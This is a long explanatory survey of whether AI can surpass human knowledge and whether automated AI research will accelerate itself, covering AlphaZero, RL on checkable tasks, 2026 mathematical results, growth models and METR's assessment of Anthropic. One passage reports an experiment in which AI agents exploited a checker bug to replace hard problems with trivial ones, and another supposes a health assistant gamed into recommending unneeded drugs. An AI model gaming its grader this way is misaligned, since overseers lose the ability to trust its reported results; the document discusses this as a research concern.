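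Sometimes there aren't enough examples anywhere. If a disease affects 500 new patients a year worldwide, and a doctor would become expert after treating twenty, a model that needs 1,000 times as many cases as the doctor would have to wait forty years for them. Running more copies of the model would not shorten the wait. A model that needs only 25 times as many would have enough after one year if every hospital shared its records, whereas most doctors would never see twenty such patients in a career.

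For a disease like this, the case for faster machine learning does depend on sample efficiency. A machine can learn less from each case than a person does, but only if its access to more cases makes up the difference. Progress on ARC-AGI-3 suggests that the gap in sample efficiency has become much smaller for short tasks that a model can explore freely. A doctor can't explore freely, because trying something to see what happens may harm the patient, and the result may not be clear for years.

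People keep their clearest advantage in work where examples are rare and results come slowly. Someone who has run one company for fifteen years has learned from a few dozen big decisions, many of them impossible to repeat, and remembers how each turned out. A model can read about thousands of other companies, which may well be worth more than fifteen years at one. But if the job depends on unwritten knowledge about this company and its people, the model has to learn it from the same few events as everyone else.

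## Whether systems trained on human work can go beyond it

A model that learns only from human writing might take in everything people know within a few months and then have nothing left to learn. It would know every field but add nothing to any of them. Learning faster wouldn't help, because the model would only get through the same material sooner.

### How an imitator can beat its teachers

Pretraining rewards a model for predicting what a person wrote, whether or not the person was right. If most writers in a corpus believe that heavy stones fall faster than light ones, the model lowers its error by making the same mistake. The best prediction of a weak chess player's next move is often a weak move. A perfect imitator would copy people's errors along with their knowledge.

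A model imitates millions of people at once, and no single person knows everything they know collectively. A geometer may be stuck on a problem because the result she needs is in a branch of number theory she has never studied. A model trained on the literature of both fields can apply that result to her problem.

A model trained on human work can also average out individual errors. Suppose that 40 percent of weak players find the good move in some chess position, while the other 60 percent split evenly among six blunders. A model that predicts these players well gives the good move a probability of 40 percent and each blunder 10 percent. If it always plays the most probable move, it plays the good move here, although most of the players it learned from blunder.

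In *Transcendence* (2024), Edwin Zhang and colleagues tested whether a model could play chess better than the people it learned from. They trained it on games between players rated no higher than 1,000, and it played at about 1,500 when it chose its most probable moves. A player rated 500 points above an opponent should score about 95 percent of the available points. A model trained on players rated up to 1,500 showed no such gain, probably because their games were less varied. Averaging people's choices also fails when most of them make the same mistake, such as believing that heavier stones fall faster.

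Predicting a text can take more skill than writing it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, gave an example in 2023. The internet probably contains a list of large numbers, each followed by the two primes that someone multiplied to get it. Writing the list takes only multiplication, but predicting the primes from their product means factoring it, which is far harder. Current models can't do this for large primes, but the example shows that pretraining can reward abilities beyond those of humans.

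A model can also guess at things that nobody has written down, though most of its guesses will be wrong. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) studies this using a statistic that Good, who wrote about the ultraintelligent machine, developed from an idea of Turing's. If 200 of the 1,000 statements in a sample appear only once, roughly a fifth of the statements still to come will be new. Discoveries must be among these new statements. Under the assumptions of an earlier proof by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala, no learning algorithm can make discoveries. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity* adds the assumption that discoveries lie on a small frontier of conjectures, with a vast number of falsehoods beyond it. This narrows the search, but the frontier also contains hallucinations (plausible false statements). To tell them from discoveries, a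 system needs a test, such as an experiment or a proof.

### AlphaZero

In a board game, the rules provide the test. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi without any human games. It has a neural network that takes in a position and produces two things, a probability for each legal move and an estimate of who will win. The network starts out with random weights, and training then repeats this loop:

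1. The program searches ahead from the current position, using the network to decide which moves to explore and to judge the positions they lead to. It does this 800 times per move and returns more often to moves that are turning out well.
2. It counts how often the search tried each move, and favours the moves with high counts when it plays.
3. It plays both sides in this way until the game ends and the rules determine the winner.
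4. Training changes the network so that its move probabilities get closer to the search counts and its estimates get closer to the actual results.
5. The improved network plays the next games.

In symbols, training reduces

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

where z is the result of the game, v is the network's estimate of it, π(a) is the share of the search that went to move a, and p(a) is the probability the network gave that move. The full version also has a small penalty on large weights.

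Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 60 percent and move B only 10 percent. The search finds that A loses a piece four moves later, so it uses 100 of its 800 tries on A and 600 on B. Training then pushes the network towards those proportions, 12.5 percent for A and 75 percent for B. The next time a similar position comes up, the network favours B from the start, and the search can look further ahead. Because the search uses the same network with more computation, it always plays somewhat better than the network alone, so the network can keep improving by learning from the search's results.

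David Silver and colleagues published the full results in *Science* in 2018. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, the leading chess program of the time, after four hours of training, and Elmo, a champion shogi program, after two. In Go, it took thirty hours to pass the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. These short times depended on 5,000 specialised chips that generated games in parallel. In a match of 1,000 chess games, AlphaZero beat Stockfish 155 times, lost 6 and drew the rest.

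An earlier experiment with AlphaGo Zero, which played only Go, compared imitation with self-play. DeepMind trained one network on the moves of strong human players and let another learn from its own games. The first predicted professionals' moves better, but the second was beating it within a day.

### Reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks

Language models can learn in a similar way when a program can check their answers. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, from January 2025, started from a pretrained model and practised on mathematics and programming problems, with no human examples of how to reason. For each problem the model wrote a group of answers, and simple rules scored them. Training then made each answer more or less likely according to

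advantage = (its score − the group's average score) / the group's standard deviation

If two of eight attempts are right, and right answers score 1 and wrong ones score 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer then gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Right answers can include steps no person would have written, and training reinforces those steps too. On problems from a competition for strong American school students, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6 to 71 percent.

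Under this formula, if all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Yang Yue and colleagues argued in 2025 that this kind of training mostly makes a model more reliable at things it could already do occasionally. When they allowed hundreds of attempts per problem, the original models solved more problems than the versions trained with reinforcement learning. So one round of training may not take a model far beyond where it started, and further progress requires a way to reach answers the model would almost never have produced.

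AlphaZero used search to find better moves than its network would have chosen alone, then trained the network on the results. Genewein and colleagues suggest that language models could do something similar by using extra computation to produce better answers than they normally would, then training on those answers. They caution that naive training on a model's own output can make the model stagnate or get worse. The extra search or checking has to add something the model didn't already have.

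In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton make the general argument that imitation can produce competence at many human tasks but can't find insights that people have not had. Amii's announcement of a talk by Sutton, *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025), describes the shift they argue for, from learning only from human data to learning from a system's own interactions and observations. Silver and Sutton's example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for formal mathematics, which began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated about 100 million more itself.

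Some researchers want systems to go beyond human work outside games and proofs, by learning from rewards based on measured results in the world. A health assistant, for example, could learn from changes in a user's heart rate, sleep and activity over many months, instead of from an expert's opinion of its advice. People would still have to choose what to measure. An assistant rewarded only for lowering a user's resting heart rate might recommend drugs that the user doesn't need.

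### The abstraction barrier

Genewein and colleagues describe a possible obstacle that they call the abstraction barrier. Current models learn from text that already describes the world in human concepts such as force, gene and interest rate. The models may be able to recombine these concepts but not form new ones from raw data. If so, their apparently superhuman abilities could reflect only superhuman speed and memory.

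They illustrate this by imagining a modern model trained on as much text as today's models, but with scientific knowledge only from before Newton. They think it highly improbable that such a model could reason its way to general relativity, let alone quantum mechanics, without calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism.

A model trained only on text from before Newton probably couldn't derive general relativity, but nobody alive then could have done it either. People needed more than two centuries to get from Newton's *Principia* to general relativity, with better telescopes, new mathematics and thousands of researchers. A fairer test would give the model instruments and the equivalent of two centuries of work, and nobody can say with confidence how it would do.

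Silver and Sutton use a very similar example for the opposite purpose. They write that a system trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events in terms of spirits, and one trained on thought from 300 years ago in terms of Newton's mechanics. They conclude that a system must be able to test inherited ideas against the world. Genewein and colleagues likewise suggest that getting past the barrier may require a shift to interactive learning. Both sides therefore agree that old text alone is not enough, but they differ on how much would have to change.

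The philosophical argument for the barrier comes from Alexander Lerchner, who coauthored *From AGI to ASI*. In *The Abstraction Fallacy*, Lerchner (2026) argues that computation is a description people impose on physical events. A voltage counts as a 1 only because someone has decided to treat it that way, and only a being with experiences can decide that. Lerchner argues that concepts depend on experience too. A program that groups pictures by colour may find the statistical centre of the red ones, but Lerchner considers this only an address in a table of numbers, not the concept of red.

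Lerchner's subject is consciousness, but superintelligence depends on what a system does, not on what it experiences, so Chalmers's answer to Searle applies here too. Lerchner could deny that a machine had concepts even if it discovered a new law of physics. To show that machines can't make such discoveries, he would also have to argue that a system without experience can't find useful regularities, and there is evidence against that claim.

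AlphaZero seems to have formed chess ideas that people didn't have. Lisa Schut and colleagues extracted patterns from its network that were rare in human play, then taught them to four leading grandmasters using example positions. All four got better at solving similar positions. But chess has 64 squares and exact rules, so this doesn't show that a machine could find an idea like "force" in raw observations of the physical world.

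*I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) argues that language models learn the compressed picture of the world that people use, rather than the world itself. If people left something out of that picture, a model can't learn it from their text.

Language models provide some evidence on each side. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman and Beauregard (2026) described invented languages to several models. The languages combined rare and unknown features, so familiar patterns often led to the wrong answer. Some models followed the rules anyway, although plausible-looking text still strongly influenced them. These models could evidently use an unfamiliar abstraction when someone explained it, which is easier than inventing one.

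*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested whether a model could recognise a conceptual advance. In one case, the model had to choose whether distant exploding stars look faint because of dark energy or because dust dims their light. The test used three historical cases and two invented ones. The model chose correctly 87 percent of the time with the real names, but only 48 percent with the names replaced, which is no better than chance. It still recognised Einstein's relativity every time, because the formula was recognisable. The model seems to have remembered which ideas were accepted without being able to tell why. But it was a small open model from 2025, far weaker than today's best.

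### Models that stop at 1913 and 1930

Hassabis has proposed a better version of the pre-Newtonian test, in which a model trained only on text up to 1911 would try to discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. By 1911 special relativity and the necessary geometry existed, and astronomers had known for half a century that Mercury's orbit did not quite fit Newton's theory.

Researchers have started building models with historical cutoffs, but the models are much too weak for this test. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) presented a model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. Its training text contained no computer programs, so they showed it a few examples in Python and asked it to write new ones. It managed only one-line programs and small changes to the examples. For its best answer, it was given a function that encoded a message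 by shifting each letter five places forward, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. This suggests it understood what it means to reverse an operation.

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained TypewriterLM on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913. It scored 43 percent on easy school science questions, where guessing gives about 25 percent, while a smaller modern model scored 77 percent. A system that has trouble with school science won't discover general relativity, so its failure to do so would not be evidence that systems trained on human work can't go beyond it.

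Part of the problem is the amount and quality of the text. DeepSeek's larger V4 model trained on more than a hundred times as many tokens as talkie. The software that scans old books also makes many mistakes. Levine and colleagues found that models trained on conventionally scanned text learned only 30 percent as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same books.

Later knowledge also leaks into these models. Talkie can give some details of the Second World War, presumably because modern introductions, footnotes or wrongly dated documents got through the filters. Its developers also used a modern Claude model to judge its answers during training. Luo and colleagues tried to avoid this by building their model's training answers almost entirely from words in the original sources. Leakage would be a serious problem in the relativity test, since a single modern footnote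 about curved space could reveal the central idea. Levine and colleagues estimate that they can collect more than a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT, though that may still be too weak to settle the question.

### The mathematics results of 2026

Mathematical results from 2026 provide a much better test, because the answers were not in any training corpus. The first famous case was the unit distance problem, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946. It asks how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős found that a suitably scaled square grid gives slightly more than n pairs, and he conjectured that no arrangement does much better. In May an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture by showing that, for some fixed ε > 0, there are arbitrarily large sets of n points with at least n^(1+ε) such pairs.

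Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, explain where the ideas came from. The points of a square grid correspond to numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced these with much more complicated number systems that contain a great many numbers of size exactly 1. Each of those numbers is a step of length one from one point to another. Mathematicians had already thought of using such systems for this problem, and the infinite sequences of them that the model needed were well known in algebra. The new idea was to let the complexity of the systems grow without limit. Most experts probably believed the conjecture, so they had little reason to look for a counterexample.

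The model produced the mathematics in one attempt, and people then used an AI tool to improve the write-up. Alon and colleagues found parts of the argument unnecessarily subtle, and one of them, Will Sawin, simplified it. *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem* (Senger, 2026) reports that Sawin also found an explicit arrangement with about n^1.014 pairs. Nobody has ruled out arrangements with as many as n^1.333.

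The disproof went beyond what anyone knew, so human knowledge does not limit what these systems can find. It also fits the abstraction barrier quite well, because the model succeeded by combining existing concepts from two fields.

The AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which OpenAI released in October among 372 mathematical results, is harder to explain this way. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating a standard approximation is as hard as some of the hardest problems in computing. Arguments in this area often encode a proposed solution as a very long string, so that a few random checks can expose a false one. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes messages from the night the proof came out by Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for years. She said that this one used "a completely new bizarre code", unlike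 the standard ones, and called it "alien craziness".

Moshkovitz also complained that the paper was impossible to read without AI help and that many citations were irrelevant. She still thinks there may be a proof with a more natural code. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026) reports that three human researchers rushed out a milestone result as rumours of the AI proof spread. But if Moshkovitz's description is right, the model invented a mathematical object that was not in the human literature. A defender of the barrier can point out that "code" was already a human concept, but human mathematicians also build new objects out of old concepts, so by this standard very few of them have crossed the barrier.

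Several results also contradicted what experts believed. OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Anthropic also refuted it in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), using a central algorithm that an internal Claude model found without human input. Computer scientists had wondered since the 1960s how quickly they could multiply two n by n tables of numbers. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that the number of steps could get as close as one liked to n². OpenAI's AI proved in October that about n^2.25 steps are enough, and in November that no method can do substantially better. A system that only repeated the consensus in its training text would have had trouble reaching these conclusions.

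People played a larger part in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. AI had already proved a weaker result that limits how far the hypothesis could fail (Aaronson, 2026, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*). The mathematician Levent Alpöge then worked with Anthropic's models on the full proof, which they released in November. Alpöge says he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). The proof therefore doesn't show that the models would have found the approach alone. But mathematicians had tried to prove the hypothesis for more than 160 years without success, so the models supplied something that people lacked.

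Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of another major conjecture, that one basic quantity in algebra is much harder to compute than a similar-looking one. Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the two proofs gave different estimates of how hard the first quantity is to compute. Because two laboratories succeeded on the same day, the result is hard to attribute to one lucky run.

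The search for unusual elliptic curves was less impressive. An elliptic curve is an equation such as y² = x³ − 2x + 1, and its rank measures how plentiful its fractional solutions are. Between August and November, AI-assisted searches raised the record rank from at least 29 to at least 32. But they used a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006, as Quanta Magazine reports in *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026). The searches added no comparable new idea, and mathematicians still don't know whether ranks can grow without limit.

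People also posed all the problems in these examples. For instance, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson and a colleague posed a conjecture about quantum computing in 2009, and an AI proved it this November, as Aaronson describes in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026). Choosing a question that is both important and answerable is a large part of research, and these results are little evidence of whether AI can do it.

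Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, consider this the main gap in physics. They sort discoveries into new solutions, new equations and new mathematical frameworks, such as calculus. They list AI examples of the first two but put only a question mark under frameworks. They also argue that AI in physics has been moving away from theory. Early programs looked for equations in data, while famous recent systems predict protein shapes or the weather very accurately without giving people a theory they can read. They attribute this shift to what developers have chosen to build, so it doesn't prove that AI can't produce theories. They wrote in July, before most of the year's mathematical results, but none of those results is a new framework for physics.

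### Grading answers that no human can judge

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis has 17.4 million lines. A person reading one line every five seconds, eight hours a day, would need more than eight years to finish it. Nobody had to read it, because it is written in Lean, a language in which a small, well-tested program checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The Lean community certified the proof the next day. The check works the same way even if the author is cleverer than every mathematician alive.

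Mathematics can largely escape what Genewein and colleagues call the evaluation problem. A system improves by raising its score, so once it passes human level it needs a grader that can still recognize better answers. Most training relies on comparisons with human answers or on people's opinions, and both become unreliable when the system's answers are better than any person could give. Suppose an economist and a superhuman model disagree about a tax reform, and the model is right. If the economist is the grader, she will mark the model down, and it will learn to agree with her.

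Even with a formal proof, someone has to check that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a 14,831-line formal version of the unit distance disproof that takes two older theorems as given, and the researchers compared both with the original sources by hand. A separate version of about 33,000 lines relies on the same two theorems.

The checking software can also have bugs. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which a group of AI agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent found a bug that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly through the group. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and finally staged a boycott, but they had no power to stop the others. More capable systems will search harder for such gaps, and an automated grader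 may miss behaviour its designers didn't anticipate.

In other fields, researchers can sometimes check a system's answers against real-world results. They can compare forecasts with the weather that follows, even if no meteorologist understands how the more accurate model works. Similarly, they can compare AlphaFold's predicted protein structures with laboratory measurements. This makes it possible to train a system well past human level, provided that the results come back quickly and in large numbers.

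Some important ideas don't make predictions more accurate at first, though. When Copernicus put the sun at the centre of the planets' orbits, his predictions were not clearly better than those of the old system, which astronomers had been adjusting for centuries. A program rewarded only for accurate predictions might have dropped his idea before Kepler could improve it. Shalyt and colleagues therefore want AI systems that can keep working on a risky hypothesis long enough to test it, which means rewarding a theory for its promise before its predictions improve.

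Genewein and colleagues discuss several ways to build graders for abilities beyond the human level. AI systems could compete, so that each one's opponents set the standard, or one system could set problems for another to solve. Developers could also use open-ended goals such as scientific progress, but feedback would be slow and rare. Another approach, which Paul Christiano and colleagues proposed in 2018, is to break a hard question into parts that a weaker judge can handle. This suits a long legal argument that a junior lawyer could check one step at a time. It is harder to apply to questions such as whether a new theory of inflation is worth ten years of research, because the answer depends on a judgement about the whole theory. Genewein and colleagues consider the general problem unsolved.

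## The view that AI research will speed itself up

Researchers can often test a change to an AI training method in hours or days, whereas a new theory of inflation may take ten years to judge. They can train one small model with the change and one without it, then compare the models' errors. Much of this work suits machines, because it happens inside a computer, many copies of an AI system can do it at once, and a program can score the results. If AI systems become good at AI research, they can help build systems that are even better at it. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement, and it is the main reason some of them expect ASI soon after AGI.

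### Four routes from AGI to ASI

Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from AGI to ASI. Developers could give an AGI more computation, or they could find a new paradigm, meaning a basic change in how AI systems work or learn. Large groups of AGIs could become superintelligent together, as in the argument from copying. AI could also improve itself by doing AI research. Several of these could happen at once. Automated researchers would speed up the other three routes, since they could look for more efficient algorithms, new paradigms and better ways for agents to cooperate.

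Scaling could be fast even without automated researchers. If effective compute keeps growing about tenfold a year, as estimated earlier, it would grow a thousandfold in three years and ten billionfold in ten. A developer that runs one copy of a model today could then run more copies than there are people on Earth. The true growth rate may be higher. Genewein and colleagues cite one estimate that algorithmic progress is sixfold a year instead of threefold, which would raise growth in effective compute to about 22-fold a year.

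Nobody knows how much growth in effective compute will improve AI. If each tenfold increase adds the same amount of ability, AI improves by that amount each year. If ability grows in proportion to effective compute, it multiplies by ten each year. Genewein and colleagues think either is possible, or anything in between. Both calculations assume that effective compute keeps growing tenfold a year, but recursive self-improvement could make it grow faster.

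### A model of the loop

Tom Davidson, who studies the transition to advanced AI at the research organisation Forethought, and others model the loop with an equation from the economics of growth:

growth rate of A = c × E^λ × A^(−β)

A is AI capability, often measured by how efficiently the software uses computation. E is research effort, and c is a constant. The exponent λ is the return to effort. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the growth rate. λ is usually lower because researchers duplicate one another's work. If λ is 0.5, doubling the growth rate takes four times the effort.

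β measures how much harder ideas become to find as the easy ones run out. If β is 0.5 and capability has quadrupled, the same effort produces only half the growth rate it did before. Chalmers's example of gains that shrink with every generation describes the same problem.

While people do the research, E grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does all of it, E grows with A, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many automated researchers. Putting A in place of E gives

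growth rate of A = c × A^(λ − β)

Growth speeds up as capability rises if λ is larger than β, and slows down if β is larger. Each doubling takes 2^−(λ−β) times as long as the one before, or 0.87 times as long when λ−β is 0.2 and 1.15 times when it is −0.2. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes a year.

| λ − β | First four doublings, in months | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold) | Time for unlimited doublings |
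|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 12, 10.4, 9.1, 7.9 | 5.8 years | 7.7 years |
| 0 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 10 years | Infinite |
| −0.2 | 12, 13.8, 15.8, 18.2 | 20.2 years | Infinite |

The total in the first row is finite because 1 + 0.87 + 0.87² + … adds up to 1/(1 − 0.87), or about 7.7. Taken literally, the calculation implies that capability becomes infinite after about 7.7 years, which is where the word "singularity" comes from. No physical system can do that. Genewein and colleagues write that frictions usually slow such growth long before the singularity, giving an S-shaped curve. They don't know when frictions would slow automated AI research.

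Whether λ is larger than β doesn't by itself determine whether the transition is fast. Suppose there are so many automated researchers that the first doubling takes six weeks instead of a year. A thousandfold gain then takes about eight months if the difference is 0.2, and only two years and four months if it is −0.2. The case for a fast transition does require a large jump in research effort when AI takes over the research, and the doublings that follow must be enough to reach ASI. Nobody knows how many doublings of software efficiency separate AGI from ASI.

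### Estimates of λ and β

The ratio λ/β is easier to measure than either number alone. Growth stays steady only if E^λ × A^(−β) stays constant, so each doubling of effort (E) has to bring λ/β doublings of capability (A). Researchers can therefore estimate the ratio from a field's history if effort rose while progress stayed roughly steady. A ratio above 1 means that λ − β is positive.

The ratio of λ to β varies widely between fields. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. But chips had improved so much in the meantime that, with λ set to 1, the researchers estimated β at only about 0.2, a ratio of about 5. For the American economy as a whole, they estimated β at about 3, a ratio of about one third.

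For AI software, Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho estimated a ratio of about 1.4 from progress in computer vision. In 2025, Davidson and Tom Houlden used a central value of about 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. If β is 0.5, a ratio of 1.2 gives a difference of 0.1, and each doubling takes 93 percent as long as the last. The best guesses therefore slightly favor acceleration, but the range also includes a marked slowdown.

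These estimates come from years when computation for experiments grew along with the number of researchers. If automated researchers multiply while the chips for their experiments do not, the returns could be lower than estimated.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Data from inside an AI company can show whether AI research has started to speed itself up. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, published a study of such data on November 5, 2026. METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment from the companies it evaluates, though they give it access to their models and let it use them for free (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

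METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to its study of Anthropic for eleven weeks, from mid-August to late October (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). It interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. The data also covered pretraining, reinforcement learning and the company's forecasts for a future model (METR, quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

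METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. It called this estimate highly uncertain and said it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 times or 3 times.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score so that researchers can compare models tested on different benchmarks. METR measured how fast Anthropic's scores rose before and after October 2025. Bot Mutiny reports that they have risen 1.9 times as fast since then as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

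The confidence interval doesn't account for uncertainty about how to analyse the data. METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when it tried other methods, and it got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR suggests that this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of its competitors. If the earlier scores were too low, part of the 1.9-fold acceleration isn't real.

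The shape of the curve is also open to dispute. The scores of Anthropic's public models could fit a single large jump when the company introduced Mythos, a new and larger family of models, with no lasting change in pace. METR also had scores for unreleased models, which make a jump alone much less plausible. But the LessWrong user dprkay (2026) redrew the graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before fits the data quite well. If so, less of the improvement needs to be explained by AI speeding up AI research, because a larger model is an ordinary result of scaling.

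Benchmark scores can also rise because people invented a new method. Epoch AI, a research institute, found that progress sped up on three of four measures of AI capability, apparently because of reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. METR's baseline period already includes the arrival of those models, so they can't easily explain the further speed-up since October 2025, though another new method might.

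### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses that perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration is due to AI, and that other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration.

If Anthropic is making progress 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reach the same figure in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a forecast from the AI Futures Project. They point out that this is a much bigger change than making every employee 1.7 times as productive. Progress also depends on computation, so researchers' own output would have to rise by a factor of more than 1.7 to speed up progress that much.

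Few forecasters had expected such a large speed-up so soon. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November was under 4 percent in even the AI Futures Project's most aggressive model. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, who studies AI risk at Redwood Research, had expected between 1.15 and 1.3 this year. The AI Futures Project moved its forecasts earlier in response.

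Karthik Tadepalli first wrote an explainer that largely endorsed METR's findings, then changed his mind. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026), he argues that METR ruled out training compute but not experimental compute, which researchers use to test ideas before a large training run. In Greenblatt's model, doubling experimental compute relative to its trend makes overall progress 1.24 times as fast, without any help from AI. If that happened at Anthropic, only a factor of about 1.5 would remain out of the 1.9.

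Tadepalli thinks it very likely that experimental compute grew faster than before, because a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to let them run more experiments. He expects this faster growth to explain about as much of the acceleration as AI assistance does.

This is a good objection to the 80 percent figure, but it includes no data on Anthropic's experiments. The causes are also harder to separate than the objection suggests. If Anthropic bought more experiments because AI had made its researchers faster, then the result is partly due to AI. The need for chips matters more for the future, because a loop that requires extra chips at every turn can go no faster than the company can obtain them.

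Even if METR's estimates are right, they do not show that λ is larger than β. When AI begins to do work that people used to do, research effort rises quickly, and progress speeds up whichever number is larger. The difference appears later, when AI does nearly all the work. The pace then keeps rising if λ is larger and starts to fall if β is larger.

### The redacted evidence

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help its competitors move faster.

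METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions about risk and say whether they depended on redacted material, but readers have to take much of the case on trust. METR also writes that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's are very unsure how to combine it. Publishing everything therefore might not settle the question.

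METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica. This is one of METR's most important findings for the view that progress will be fast, but outsiders can't check it because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

Anthropic described the speed-up from AI slightly differently in public and in private. Its public report in August called the speed-up significant but less than double. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, and that Anthropic thought the true figure could plausibly be higher but was more likely to be lower. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is much smaller than the uncertainty in either number, but "roughly 2" would have given readers a different impression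 than the public wording did.

The factor matters partly because Anthropic has a threshold at which AI's contribution to research should serve as an early warning. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed this threshold.

### How much faster researchers work

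In a paper on AI that builds AI, Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. By the third quarter, the figure was more than 45 times, according to a securities filing that Infobae covered in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). Anthropic warned that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

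Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that even the eightfold increase implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's output, if each line of code is as useful as before. Others at METR disagree with him.

How much extra code speeds up research depends on how important code is to the work. Suppose a researcher's output is code^s × other work^(1−s), where s is the importance of code. If code increases eightfold and other work stays the same, output rises by a factor of 2.8 when s is a half, but only 1.7 when s is a quarter. The assumption about quality is also doubtful, because code that passes tests may not be useful. METR's *Notes* record a March finding that project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the automated tests in one well-known benchmark, though that study used older models.

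In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic also estimated that Claude led 26 percent of AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from under 1 percent in February. Anthropic's own models produced the ratings behind this estimate. The increase is large, but it doesn't show how much faster the research is going. If AI leads the easiest quarter of the work and people take as long as before on the rest, the project still takes at least three quarters as long as it would otherwise, and probably longer.

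Researchers' own impressions suggest a far larger effect. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff used emoji reactions to report how much the latest model sped up their work, and the reported figure reached 12 times in October. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, but Tadepalli and METR's Ajeya Cotra both used them to show how AI assistance could account for the whole acceleration. Tadepalli had found that making researchers seven times as fast would make overall progress about 1.6 times as fast.

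He now thinks seven is far too high. By his calculation, a company whose researchers are seven times as fast with AI should prefer losing 98 percent of them, or 91 percent of its experimental compute, to giving up the AI. The 98 percent figure fits a rule in which a team's output grows with the square root of its size. Under that rule, the remaining fiftieth of the staff would produce about a seventh as much. Tadepalli doubts that researchers at Anthropic would accept such a trade.

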